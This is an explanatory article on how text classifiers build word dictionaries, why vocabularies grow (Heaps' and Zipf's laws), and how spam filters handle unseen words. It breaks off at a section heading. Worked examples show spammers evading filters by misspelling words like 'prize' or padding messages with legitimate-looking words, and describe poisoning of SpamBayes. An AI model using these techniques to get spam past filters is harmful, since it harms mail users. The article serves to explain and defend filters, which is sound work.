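# Word dictionaries in text classifiers: why they grow, and how misspellings get past fixed vocabularies

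## What does a text classifier use a word dictionary for?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes. A newspaper archive may use one to sort articles by topic, and a shop may use one to separate favourable reviews from hostile ones. The best-known example is the spam filter, which sorts mail into spam (unsolicited mail sent indiscriminately) and ham (legitimate mail). Some classifiers use rules that experts write by hand. Others use rules that an algorithm learns from example documents labelled by people. The textbook chapter *Text classification and Naive Bayes* (2009) gives a practical reason for preferring learned rules. Almost anybody can decide whether a document is about China, but people who can write and maintain good rules are hard to find.

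Learning algorithms work on numbers, and most need the same quantity of numbers for every document, however long it is. Many classifiers convert text to this form with a dictionary, a stored table that maps each known word to an index (its position in a list). The set of words in the table is the classifier's vocabulary. Because the dictionary gives "prize" the same index in every message, whatever the algorithm learned about "prize" from old mail applies to new mail.

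The designer has to decide whether to let the dictionary grow as new text arrives. If it grows, it has no clear limit, because people keep producing new names, technical terms and typing errors, and it takes up more and more memory. If the designer freezes it, anyone can get past the filter by writing words that are not in it. Researchers at Yahoo had to deal with both problems. In *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) described spammers who used rare variants and misspellings such as "viogra", which designers traditionally left out to keep the dictionary manageable. A companion paper, *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* (2009), explains that designers left such words out because filters at the big webmail services handle billions of emails a day under severe limits on memory and time.

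### From a message to a row of counts

The program begins by splitting the text into tokens. A token is one occurrence of a word in running text. A type is a distinct word form, which counts once however often it occurs. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, find 16 tokens but only 14 types in a sentence about a picnic, because "the" occurs three times. (They call the occurrences "instances" and reserve "token" for the word pieces that language models use. Work on spam filters mostly keeps the older sense.)

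The designer has to choose whether to count punctuation marks as tokens and whether to treat "They" and "they" as one type or two. A spam filter's designer might keep capitals because the capitals in "FREE" are themselves a clue, but then the dictionary needs separate entries for "free", "Free" and "FREE".

Next the program counts. scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, part of the user guide to a popular Python library for machine learning, works through four very short documents. On its default settings the library drops punctuation, turns capitals into small letters and ignores one-letter words. That leaves nine types, which it numbers from 0 in alphabetical order:

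| | and | document | first | is | one | second | the | third | this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Index** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| This is the first document. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| This is the second second document. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| And the third one. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is this the first document? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

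The words and their index numbers make up the dictionary. The classifier receives each row below them in place of a sentence. Researchers call this representation a bag of words because it records which words occur and how often, but discards their order. The first and last rows are identical, although one sentence is a statement and the other a question. The library's maintainers call the representation simplistic but surprisingly useful in practice.

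Real tables are much wider. By scikit-learn's estimate, 10,000 short documents such as emails contain about 100,000 distinct words in total, while each document uses 100 to 1,000. More than 99% of the entries are usually zeros, so programs generally store only the nonzero ones.

When a new message comes in, the program looks up each token in the dictionary and adds one to the count at that token's index. A token that isn't in the dictionary is called an unseen word. The row has no position for it, so the library skips it. With the nine-word dictionary above, the sentence "Something completely new" becomes a row of nine zeros.

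### From counts to a decision

Alongside the dictionary, the classifier keeps a list of weights, one for each index. A weight is a learned number that gives the size and direction of a word's effect: positive weights push the decision towards spam, negative ones towards ham. A linear classifier multiplies each count by the weight at the same index, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

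Here xᵢ is the number of times word i occurs in the message, wᵢ is its weight, b is the constant, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The classifier labels the message as spam if the score is above zero.

A toy filter with five words is enough to follow the arithmetic. Its weights are made-up numbers that keep the sums easy, and they are no evidence about how any real filter behaves. The constant is −2.0, so a message without a single known word counts as ham. For the message "Claim your free prize" the calculation runs as follows:

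| Index | Word | Weight | Count | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | claim | +0.9 | 1 | +0.9 |
| 1 | free | +1.2 | 1 | +1.2 |
| 2 | meeting | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | prize | +2.1 | 1 | +2.1 |
| 4 | your | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The products add up to 4.2, the constant brings the score down to 2.2, and the filter marks the message as spam. "Your meeting" scores −3.5 and goes to the inbox.

Suppose a school writes "Claim your prize" to the winner of its raffle. The filter gives this legitimate message a score of 1.0 and blocks it, an error called a false positive. Losing a letter usually does more harm than receiving a stray advertisement, so it makes sense to set a limit on false positives first and then see how much spam the filter still catches. Attenberg and colleagues did this by measuring the share of spam their filter detected when it misclassified 1% of ham. With a constant of −3.5, the toy filter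 would give the school's message a score of −0.5 and let it through. "Claim your free prize" would still count as spam, but its score would fall from 2.2 to 0.7, so a spammer would need to lower it by much less to get past the filter.

Real weights come from training. Naive Bayes, for example, counts words in labelled documents to estimate how common each class is and how often each word occurs within it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the method back to 1961, when it was used to sort documents by subject. Given a new message, the algorithm multiplies the probability of a class by the probability of every token in the message given that class. It does the same for the other class and picks the one with the larger product. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another once the class is known. In fact,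 words such as "free" and "prize" tend to occur together, but the simplification keeps the number of quantities to estimate manageable.

In practice programs add logarithms, since a long product of small probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to represent. Taking logarithms also turns naive Bayes into a linear classifier. With two classes, the weights and the constant are:

wᵢ = log P(word i | spam) − log P(word i | ham)

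b = log P(spam) − log P(ham)

A word that occurs in the training spam but never in the training ham causes trouble here. Its estimated probability in ham is zero, and one such word would rule out ham whatever else the message contained. The standard repair is add-one smoothing, which adds one to every count:

P(word | class) = (occurrences of the word in the class + 1) / (tokens in the class + types in the vocabulary)

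*Text classification and Naive Bayes* gives an example with two classes, "about China" and "not about China". Three training documents are about China and contain eight tokens, five of which are "Chinese". The only other document reads "Tokyo Japan Chinese". The vocabulary has six types, so the smoothed probability of "Chinese" is (5 + 1)/(8 + 6), or 3/7, in the first class and (1 + 1)/(3 + 6), or 2/9, in the second. The weight of "Chinese" is the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities, about +0.66. "Tokyo" and "Japan" get about −1.13 each. Three of the four training documents are about China, so the constant is log 3, or about 1.10. A new document with three occurrences of "Chinese" and one each of "Tokyo" and "Japan" scores about 0.80. The score is positive, so the classifier labels the document "about China".

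Smoothing only helps words that are in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin say to drop a word that occurs in no training document of either class, and scikit-learn does the same. Jurafsky and Martin's example is the film review "predictable with no fun". The word "with" never occurred in the training reviews, so the algorithm removes it and classifies the review using the other three words.

Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine are two other common ways to set the weights. Unlike naive Bayes, they adjust all the weights together until the sum separates the classes well. When they run on a bag of words, they need the same dictionary.

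### What an adversary wants and knows

Spammers, unlike most people who write film reviews, care how a program will sort their text, and they adapt. Spam detectors were among the first uses of machine learning in computer security, which is why they were the first to come under attack, according to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020).

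*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. In evasion, the adversary changes a message, and therefore the counts in the sum above, so that a trained filter misclassifies it. In poisoning, the adversary supplies misleading training data so that the filter learns the wrong weights for that sum.

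Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attack on spam classification to 2008. Such attacks have targeted SpamBayes, a filter that scores each token by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* describes how training SpamBayes on the attackers' messages raised the spam score of every token in its dictionary. Higher scores make the filter more likely to block legitimate mail, which soon makes it useless to its users. Webmail is easier to attack because anyone can open an account. Attenberg and colleagues warned that spammers could sign up as users and report their own mail as legitimate.

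Misspelling is a form of evasion. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes it alongside a second trick, in which the spammer leaves the suspicious words alone and adds "good words" typical of legitimate mail. If the spammer adds "meeting" twice to "Claim your free prize", the toy score falls from 2.2 to −0.8 and the message gets through. Some classifiers count each word at most once per message, which Jurafsky and Martin say often works better. The score would then be 0.7, and the message would still count as spam. A good word helps the spammer only if it is in the vocabulary and has a negative weight, whereas a misspelled "prize" helps because it isn't in the vocabulary.

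A spammer wants the filter to deliver the message and a person to understand it. A string of random letters would pass the toy filter with a score of −2.0, but no reader would understand it. The need to be understood limits how far a spammer can distort a word, though perhaps not by much. Biggio and Roli trace this field of research back to work from 2004 onwards by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek, who showed that a few careful changes could fool linear spam filters without making the text much less readable.

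Biggio and Roli's typical adversary knows what kind of features and algorithm the filter uses, but has neither its training data nor its weights. Such an adversary can still collect similar mail, train a substitute filter on it and practise on that. According to *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Lowd and Meek thought it unrealistic to assume a spammer would have the filter itself. The spammer would have to guess which words count as good, or send test messages and see what happens to them. Later researchers simulated the guessing by taking the most frequent words in legitimate mail.

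Researchers also test filters against a worst case, an attacker who knows every weight. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* describes one such test from 2014, which compared a linear support vector machine with logistic regression. The two were equally accurate on unaltered messages, but logistic regression performed better once the attacker added the most effective good words. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to its performance against an attacker.

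Spammers can get a lot of spam past a filter without knowing its exact weights. The survey *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) cites results in which adding a fairly small number of easily identified good words could get about half of the currently blocked spam through. Misspelling bad words probably takes even less knowledge. A spammer needs some idea of what the recipients' legitimate mail looks like to choose good words, but anyone who has read a few spam emails could guess that "prize" counts against a message and disguise it.

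## Why does the dictionary grow with the training data, and what does storing it cost?

People use a few words constantly and most words rarely, so each new batch of text contains some words that have not appeared before. New words appear at a rate regular enough to describe with a short formula.

### Heaps' law and Zipf's law

Heaps' law, which some linguists call Herdan's law, relates the number of types V in a collection to the number of tokens T:

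V = kT^b

The constants k and b differ from one collection to another. Since b is less than one, the vocabulary grows more slowly than the text, but the formula has no upper limit. A textbook page, Stanford NLP's *Heaps' law* (2008), gives typical values of 30 to 100 for k and about 0.5 for b. For Reuters-RCV1, a large collection of newswire articles, the best fit is k = 44 and b = 0.49. At 1,000,020 tokens the formula predicts

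44 × 1,000,020^0.49 ≈ 38,323 types

and the actual number is 38,365.

With ten times as much text, the predicted number of types grows by a factor of 10^0.49, or about 3.1, to roughly 118,400. New types become scarcer as the text grows. The first million tokens added one new type for every 26 tokens, while the next nine million would add about 80,100 more, or one for every 112 tokens. Doubling the dictionary takes about 4.1 times as much text.

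Heaps' law follows from an older regularity, Zipf's law, which is about how often each word occurs. Rank the types in a collection from the most frequent to the least. The frequency of the type at rank r is then roughly

f(r) = C / r^a

where C is a constant and a is close to 1 for common words. With a = 1, the tenth word on the list occurs a tenth as often as the first. The result is extremely lopsided. In the Reuters collection, by the counts of Stanford NLP, the 150 most common words make up 47% of the tokens once numbers are out of the way. Deleting all 150 shortens the dictionary only from 391,523 entries to 391,373. Nearly all the entries belong to words that account for little of the text.

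To get from one law to the other, treat a text as a series of independent draws from an urn, in which the word at rank r comes up with probability p(r) = C/r^a. The chance that this word has still not come up after T draws is (1 − p(r))^T. The expected number of different words is therefore

V(T) = Σ [1 − (1 − p(r))^T]

with the sum running over all ranks. Fontanelli and Li (2026), in *Quadratic Term Correction on Heaps' Law*, point out that ecologists worked with such formulas as early as 1971, to find how many species a sample of a given size should contain.

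Each term in the sum is close to 1 if the word is common enough to have appeared and close to 0 if it is too rare. In a million draws, a word with a probability of one in a million has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. A word with a probability of one in 100,000 is almost certain to appear, and one with a probability of one in 100 million has about a 1% chance. So V(T) is roughly the number of words whose probability is above 1/T. Setting C/r^a equal to 1/T and solving for r gives r = (CT)^(1/a). The number of types therefore grows in proportion to T^(1/a), which is Heaps' law with b = 1/a.

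Words in real text depend on one another, unlike words drawn from an urn. For example, someone who has just used the word "earthquake" is likely to use it again soon. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives the result for a much wider class of processes, including some in which words depend on others far away, provided that the dependence is not too strong.

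If a were exactly 1, b would also be 1, and the dictionary would grow as fast as the text. Counts from very large collections explain why it grows more slowly. Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2025), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, studied six collections with more than a billion words each and found that Zipf's law has two parts. Among the most frequent words, a is near 1. Somewhere between rank 5,000 and rank 58,000, depending on the collection, frequencies begin to drop faster, and a rises to between 1.79 and 1.90. New entries are rare words, so the steeper part should determine how fast the dictionary grows. Its values of a imply that b is between 0.53 and 0.56. Direct measurements of vocabulary growth in the same study gave 0.53 to 0.61, which is close, given how crude the derivation is.

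### What the largest counts contain

The same six collections indicate how big an uncapped dictionary becomes. A hapax is a type that occurs exactly once in a collection. The last two columns are calculated from counts by Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues.

| Collection | Tokens (billions) | Types (millions) | Hapaxes as a share of types | Tokens per new word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English books | 2.62 | 3.14 | 42% | 1,970 |
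| Spanish web pages | 1.89 | 3.70 | 51% | 990 |
| Turkish web pages | 2.64 | 9.80 | 53% | 510 |
| English tweets | 1.80 | 2.84 | 50% | 1,260 |
| Spanish tweets | 1.80 | 4.31 | 59% | 710 |
| Turkish tweets | 1.80 | 13.26 | 62% | 220 |

The last column uses the Good–Turing estimate, which puts the chance that the next token is a new word at the number of hapaxes divided by the number of tokens. If you remove a random token from the collection, its word will be missing from the rest only if the token was a hapax. English tweets contain 1,427,618 hapaxes among 1.8 billion tokens, so the chance of this is about one in 1,260, and the next token from the same source should have about the same chance of being new.

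At that rate, only about one in 63 twenty-word English tweets would contain an unseen word, if the dictionary held every word from the first 1.8 billion tokens. Among the 20 million tokens in a million such tweets, close to 16,000 would still be unseen. The estimate also assumes that the new text comes from the same source as the old, so a designer can't use it to predict how many unseen words to expect from spammers who make up spellings on purpose.

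Many of the millions of types in a large collection do not appear in ordinary dictionaries. The second edition of the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines a little over 600,000 words, and Stanford NLP notes that most large collections contain far more types than that. Names are one reason, because the *OED* leaves out the names of most people, places, products and genes. Numbers and spelling errors also speed up the growth. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues describe the rarest entries in their lists as a mix of newly coined words, technical terms, variants of common words and typing errors. People writing informally add slang and abbreviations.

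The size of the dictionary also depends on the language's grammar. Turkish builds words by stringing endings together. *Ev* means "house", *evler* means "houses" and *evlerimizde* means "in our houses". An English dictionary that already has "in", "our" and "houses" needs no new entry for "in our houses", but a Turkish one needs a separate entry for each combination that people write. A set of Turkish tweets contains nearly five times as many types as a set of English tweets with the same number of tokens.

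The counting rules can make as much difference as the language. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues removed numbers and punctuation and changed capitals to lowercase, while Google's researchers kept more. In *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, Franz and Brants (2006) counted just over a trillion tokens from public web pages and discarded every word that occurred fewer than 200 times, which left 13,588,391 types. A word right at that cutoff occurs about once in five billion tokens, so a collection the size of the English books above would most likely contain it once or not at all. Google's list is still more than four times as long as the list from the books, even though the books' list includes hapaxes. Part of the reason is probably that Google counted each date written with slashes, web address or email address as a single token (Brants and Franz, 2006, *Web 1T 5-gram Version 1*), and web addresses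 provide an almost endless supply of new types.

### Does the growth level off?

A dictionary has a maximum size in principle, because there are only so many strings of letters of any given length, but training data is unlikely to reach it. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) includes such a limit in its equations because every real system is finite, then treats it as infinite for practical purposes because no observer gets near it. Evidence from language supports this: Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, cites an analysis of collections with more than 100 billion tokens, including millions of books, in which the number of distinct words showed no sign of settling at a constant.

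The more serious doubt is about the exponent. If b itself shrinks as the text gets longer, forecasts from Heaps' law will be too high, perhaps by a lot. Fontanelli and Li tested this on twenty books, from Descartes's *Discourse on Method* with 23,037 tokens to *War and Peace* with 566,051. On a plot with logarithmic scales, Heaps' law is a straight line. For nearly every book the actual curve bent downwards, and a formula with one extra term followed it almost perfectly:

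log V = c₀ + c₁ log T + c₂ (log T)²

Across the twenty books, the median c₁ was 1.03 and the median c₂ was −0.021 when the data points were spaced evenly on the logarithmic scale. The slope of this curve at any point serves as the value of b there. For *War and Peace*, it falls from about 0.73 after a thousand tokens to about 0.44 at the end of the novel, so a single exponent is only an approximation, even within one book.

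Extrapolating the curve much further would be a mistake. With the median coefficients, the slope reaches zero at around 45 billion tokens, after which the number of types would have to fall. That is impossible, since adding text cannot remove types that have already occurred. The curve also fits poorly long before that point. At 1.8 billion tokens its slope is about 0.14, but the number of types in the English tweets grew much faster than that.

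The hapaxes make it possible to check this. By the Good–Turing estimate, the vocabulary grows by N₁/T types per token, where N₁ is the number of hapaxes. If hapaxes make up a share h of all types, the growth rate is hV/T, and if h stays constant, the solution is V = kT^h. The share of hapaxes is therefore the exponent of Heaps' law at the collection's present size. *Corrections of Zipf's and Heaps' Laws Derived from Hapax Rate Models* (2023) treats a constant share as the simplest of four models and derives corrected versions of both laws from how the share changes with text length.

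For English tweets the share is 50%, so the vocabulary was still growing with an exponent of about 0.5 when the count stopped. A novel by one author, with a limited cast and setting, is a poor guide to what millions of people write. English books are the only one of the six collections whose share, 42%, is clearly below the whole range of fitted exponents, so growth there had probably slowed by the end. Dębowski lists studies in which the share falls steadily and others in which it falls and then rises again.

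A recent theory does predict an eventual ceiling. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, models a language as a large random set of grammar rules and finds that the exponent b should decline slowly as a text gets longer, then drop more sharply as the text uses up a finite stock of words. De Giuli compares the prediction with published counts for seven languages. In English, French, German and Spanish, a single exponent between 0.51 and 0.60 fitted each language's data over a wide range. The exponent fell from 0.77 to 0.26 in Chinese, from 0.65 to 0.39 in Russian and from 0.65 to 0.47 in Hebrew. All seven curves flattened at the largest sizes.

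De Giuli estimates a total stock of about two million words from the flattening of vocabulary growth in a collection of English fiction. But the English tweets contain 2.84 million types, and Google's web pages had 13.6 million after the cutoff, so the estimate can only describe that collection and the way its compilers counted it. People also write in other genres and keep making up names. The work on deviations gives a designer good reason to expect slower growth than a simple power law predicts, but it doesn't establish a size at which it would be safe to stop adding entries.

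### From types to bytes

Each type's index and weight usually take four bytes apiece. The string takes about one byte per letter in English, plus the memory used to look it up.

Search engines have the same problem, and their designers have worked out ways to pack strings more tightly. Stanford NLP compares four ways to store the dictionary of the Reuters collection:

| Method | Size in MB |
|---|---|
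| Same width for every entry | 11.2 |
| One long string, with a pointer to each word | 7.6 |
| The same, with words grouped in blocks | 7.1 |
| The same, with blocks and front coding | 5.9 |

The simplest method gives every entry the same width, which wastes space on short words. The second method runs all the words together in alphabetical order and stores a pointer to the start of each one. Grouping the words into blocks removes most of those pointers, because the program stores one per block and reads through the block to find a word. Larger blocks save more space but make each lookup slower. Front coding saves space because neighbouring words in an alphabetical list tend to begin with the same letters. For "prize", "prizes" and "prizewinner", it stores "prize" once and then only the endings.

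The best method reduces storage for the dictionary's roughly 400,000 entries from about 28 bytes each to 15. This is a one-time saving, and with b = 0.49, the dictionary takes up as much space as before once the text has grown by a factor of 3.7. Some of the most compact schemes also can't add words to an existing dictionary. A minimal perfect hash function, for example, assigns each known word its own number, but adding a single word means computing a new function. Stanford NLP therefore considers such functions unusable where the dictionary keeps changing.

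An ordinary linear classifier needs only a modest amount of memory. At 28 bytes an entry, the 2.84 million types from English tweets would need about 80 MB. The weights would take up only 11 MB of that. Ganchev and Dredze, who were trying to make text classifiers smaller, also found that the strings took up more memory than the weights. A webmail service that keeps a separate filter for every user needs this memory many times over.

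Neural classifiers need far more space per word. In place of a single weight they store an embedding, a list of perhaps 300 learned numbers that together represent the word. At four bytes a number, a table for the English tweets takes up

2,839,568 × 300 × 4 bytes ≈ 3.4 GB

and one for the Turkish tweets about 15.9 GB. Half of the English table would hold embeddings for hapaxes, and a single occurrence is very little to learn 300 numbers from.

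Most classifiers built on language models avoid tables of this size by storing a fixed list of word pieces instead of whole words, but the table can still be a large part of the model. BERT-base, which Google released in 2018 and many classifiers build on, stores 768 learned numbers for each of its 30,522 pieces. That is about 23 million numbers, roughly a fifth of the model's 110 million. XLM-RoBERTa-base covers a hundred languages and has about 250,000 pieces. Its table holds about 192 million numbers, close to 70% of the model's total.

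### More clues, more entries

Designers also enlarge dictionaries deliberately. The programmer Paul Graham, whose 2002 essay "A Plan for Spam" made statistical filters popular, at first ignored capitals and treated most punctuation as a gap between words. In the next version, which Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, describes, capitals counted, exclamation marks counted as part of a word, and words in the subject line, the address lines or a web address carried a label for their location. The first filter recognised about 23,000 distinct strings and the second about 187,000. (Graham calls them tokens, as spam filter documentation generally does. In the terms used here they are types.)

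Part of that increase came from growth in the mail collection. Graham had about 4,000 legitimate emails at the time of the first filter and around 10,000 by the time of the second. With b between 0.5 and 0.6, two and a half times as much mail would multiply the number of types by 1.6 to 1.7. The dictionary grew eightfold, so the finer rules probably accounted for roughly a fivefold increase.

Graham got better clues in return. The old filter gave every form of "free" the same spam probability, 76%. The new one gave "free" 98% in a subject line and 65% in the body of a message. But finer distinctions leave fewer examples of each form, which Graham compares to having a smaller mail collection. A filter might have plenty of data on "free!!" and none on "free" with seven exclamation marks. When the exact form was missing, Graham's filter used a less specific one, such as "free!" or plain "free".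 Keeping capitals also led the filter to block a legitimate message from Egypt because the sender had typed it entirely in capitals.

Counting pairs of neighbouring words makes a dictionary grow even faster. Developers of SpamBayes, the filter from the poisoning attacks mentioned earlier, tried this in December 2003. Adding pairs to single words increased the database from 2,544 KB to 10,288 KB, according to figures quoted in *How low can you go?* (Montanaro, 2003). After training on 190 messages, it held 51,378 entries, 89% of them hapaxes. Montanaro let another copy train itself overnight, after which it held 198,747 entries from 1,089 messages.

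### How designers cap the dictionary

The simplest way to limit the dictionary is to set a minimum count. The designer counts every type in one pass through the training data and keeps only those that occur at least two, five or, in Google's case, 200 times. For the English tweets, a minimum of two would remove half the dictionary and save 1.7 GB of the neural table above, but the removed words make up only 0.08% of the tokens. For the Turkish tweets, the same rule removes 62% of the types but less than half a percent of the tokens.

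Even with a minimum count, the dictionary keeps growing, though from a lower starting point. By the derivation above, the number of types that occur at least five times also grows as a power of the length of the text. A designer with a strict memory limit can instead keep a top-k list, which contains only the k most frequent types and so stays the same size however much data comes in. The frequency a word needs to make the list then depends on the other words in the collection, and a word can drop off because others have become more frequent.

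Both rules judge a word by its frequency, but a rare word can still be a good clue. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source spam filter, has a setting for using hapaxes (words seen only once) when it classifies a message. The setting is on by default because, according to the description reproduced in Danami's *Learning Settings*, hapaxes make the filter catch significantly more. The SpamBayes developers had mixed experiences with removing them. According to *Hapaxes?* (Cowles, 2003), hapaxes made up about half of an average database, and deleting them from a well-trained one had little effect on the scores. Deleting them caused problems in filters that kept learning, because if the program deletes all hapaxes every night, a strong clue that arrives once a day never reaches a count of two. This may explain why the two projects seem to disagree, since the value of a hapax depends on whether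 the filter has finished training.

Filters that learn continuously can instead use expiry, which removes entries that have gone unused for a long time. SpamAssassin's *sa-learn*, the manual for the filter's training program, explains that the filter can train itself on the mail it receives, and that without expiry its database could grow until it filled the disk. The default limit is 150,000 entries (about 6 MB), roughly a nineteenth of the number of types in the English tweets. If its dictionary grew as fast as it does for the Reuters articles, a filter would reach this limit after about 16 million tokens, and probably sooner with real mail, because emails contain addresses and codes.

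Each entry has a time stamp, which the filter updates when the word helps to classify a message. According to the wiki of Apache, the foundation behind SpamAssassin, the filter also updates it when it learns from a message containing the word. Automatic expiry starts only if the database has exceeded its limit, at least 12 hours have passed since the last attempt, and the oldest and newest time stamps are at least 12 hours apart. The program then calculates how many entries to keep, which is 75% of the limit or 100,000, whichever is larger. With the default limit, that is 112,500. If there are fewer than 1,000 entries to remove, the program stops, because the gain would not be worth the effort.

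Next, the program sets how long an entry can go unused before it is removed. On a first run, it tries limits from 12 hours to 256 days, doubling each time, and counts how many entries exceed each one. It picks the limit that removes the most entries without exceeding the target. Suppose the database holds 150,001 entries and the target is 37,501. If 60,000 entries have gone unused for more than four days and 30,000 for more than eight, the program chooses eight days and removes 30,000. Later runs usually estimate the limit from the previous run. Most database software does not shrink a file when entries are removed, so the program finishes by copying the remaining entries into a new file.

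Common words survive every run because they appear almost every day, and according to Apache's wiki, the most important entries are never deleted. The rule can also protect a recent word seen only once, which a minimum count would delete. This gives the daily clue in Cowles's example time to build up. The *Bayes expiry module* in Rspamd, another open-source filter, similarly gives each entry a set lifetime, but exempts words in its "common" category.

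Expiry removes the filter's record of old spam. Once the filter drops a spelling that spammers stopped using months ago, a spammer can use it again, and the filter will treat it as an unseen word.

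## What happens to a message's score when a word is missing from the vocabulary?

Suppose a spammer sends "Claim your free pr1ze" to the toy filter, whose constant is −2.0. The dictionary has no entry for "pr1ze", so the program skips it. The message loses the 2.1 that "prize" would have added, and its score falls from 2.2 to 0.1, which barely counts as spam. If the spammer writes "fr3e" as well, only "claim" adds to the score, which falls to −1.1, and the message goes to the inbox. With the more cautious constant of −3.5, "pr1ze" alone would have been enough to get the message into the inbox.

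Dropping a word amounts to giving it a weight of zero, as if it were equally common in spam and ham. The score loses whatever the correct spelling would have contributed, which can hurt honest senders too. "Claim your prize at the meeting" scores −0.5 and gets through, but if the sender types "meetnig", the score rises to 1.0 and the filter blocks the message.

Stanford lecture slides from 2025, also titled *Text classification and Naive Bayes*, nevertheless recommend dropping unseen words, because knowing which class has more of them doesn't generally help. Running them through the add-one formula would be worse. In the earlier example about China, an unseen word would get a probability of 1/14 in one class and 1/9 in the other, only because the first class has more training text. This gives the word a weight of −0.44, so any two unseen words would take the test document's score from 0.80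 to −0.08 and change its label.

A spam filter trained on more spam than legitimate mail would count every unseen word as a sign that a message is legitimate. Tim Peters, a developer of SpamBayes, told the software entrepreneur Gary Robinson (2002) that users would probably create this imbalance by training the filter on all their spam but no further legitimate mail.

Another option is the unknown symbol, a single entry that stands for every unseen word. The training program can learn a weight for it by replacing rare words in the training data with the symbol. The filter then records that a message contains an unseen word, but not which one, so "pr1ze" gets the same weight as a new client's surname.

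SpamBayes tried something similar with very long strings, which it had been skipping. According to its *Pre-Sourceforge ChangeLog*, Peters made the program replace them with a token that gave a brief hint about what it had skipped and how much. Over 20 test runs, the number of different spam messages that got through fell from 336 to 302, and false positives stayed at 8. Peters didn't know why it helped. The hint carries more information than a bare unknown symbol would, so the result is only weak evidence that a shared entry would help with short misspellings.

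### Graham's scoring rule

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, gave unseen words a default probability instead. Graham's filter stores a spam probability for each word in place of a weight. If a word occurs b times in N_s spam messages and g times in N_h legitimate ones, its probability is

p = (b/N_s) / (b/N_s + 2g/N_h)

Graham doubled each word's ham count to make false positives rarer. He capped the ratios of spam count to spam messages and doubled ham count to ham messages at 1, and kept the word's spam probability between 0.01 and 0.99. With 4,000 messages of each kind, a word that occurs 18 times in spam and once in ham gets a probability of 18/(18 + 2), or 0.9. If a word's spam count plus its doubled ham count is less than 5, the filter treats it as unseen instead of calculating a probability for it.

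When a message arrives, the program picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities are farthest from the neutral value of 0.5. It combines them with this formula:

P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

Graham's filter marks a message as spam if P, the message's spam probability, is above 0.9. It gives an unseen word a spam probability of 0.4, a value Graham found by trial and error. He reasoned that spammers keep using the same words, so a new word is probably fairly innocent.

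Take a short message with two tokens at 0.9 and nothing else that points either way. Its combined probability is

0.9 × 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.81/0.82 ≈ 0.988

If the spammer replaces one of the two words with an unseen spelling, this becomes

0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36/0.42 ≈ 0.857

which is below the threshold, so the filter delivers the message. Taking the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for each token turns the rule into a sum of weights like the toy filter's. A token at 0.9 has a weight of +2.20 and one at 0.4 has a weight of −0.41. The misspelling therefore removes evidence of spam and adds a little evidence of ham.

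A spammer could also leave both words unchanged and add six nonsense strings, which would lower the message's score from 0.988 to 0.877. A post in the MHonArc mailing-list archive (2004) warned that nonsense words would probably overwhelm filters that copied Graham's essay too literally.

Graham's first version used a default of 0.2 for unknown words, according to the SpamBayes developers, who raised it to 0.5 in their program. In Peters's tests on message bodies, the change cut the share of missed spam by over a third, and most of the gain seemed to come from very short messages. False positives rose, but too few occurred for the increase to be statistically significant. In the two-word example, a default of 0.2 gives 0.692 and a default of 0.5 gives exactly 0.9, which still isn't above Graham's threshold. With a neutral default, a misspelled word no longer counts as evidence that the message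 is legitimate, but the filter still loses the evidence of spam that the original word would have provided.

### Why long messages are different

At 0.4, an unseen word is only 0.1 away from neutral. A long message usually contains at least fifteen tokens that are farther away, so the unseen word is left out and has no direct effect on the score. The token that would have ranked sixteenth takes the place of the word that the spammer disguised.

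How much a missing word changes the score depends on the rest of the message. One ordinary spam among Graham's examples had more than fifteen tokens at 0.99, some from the text and some from the headers (the lines that record a message's sender and route). If its sender had disguised one of the fifteen tokens used for the score, another token at 0.99 would have replaced it and the score would have stayed the same. This may be why Graham still had no trouble catching spam with misspelled words in January 2003.

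Graham's second example was less typical. It contained "madam", "promotion" and "republic" at 0.99, but also words such as "shortest" and "sorry" that pointed towards ham. It scored 0.9027, which means odds of about 9.3 to 1 that the message was spam. "Madam" alone multiplies the odds by 99, so without it they would be about 0.094 to 1. The sixteenth token would take its place, but it can't be farther from neutral than the fifteenth, "valuable" at 0.823, so it could multiply the odds by 4.7 at most. Disguising "madam" would therefore have cut the spam probability from 0.90 to 0.30 or less.

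### Robinson's formula for rare words

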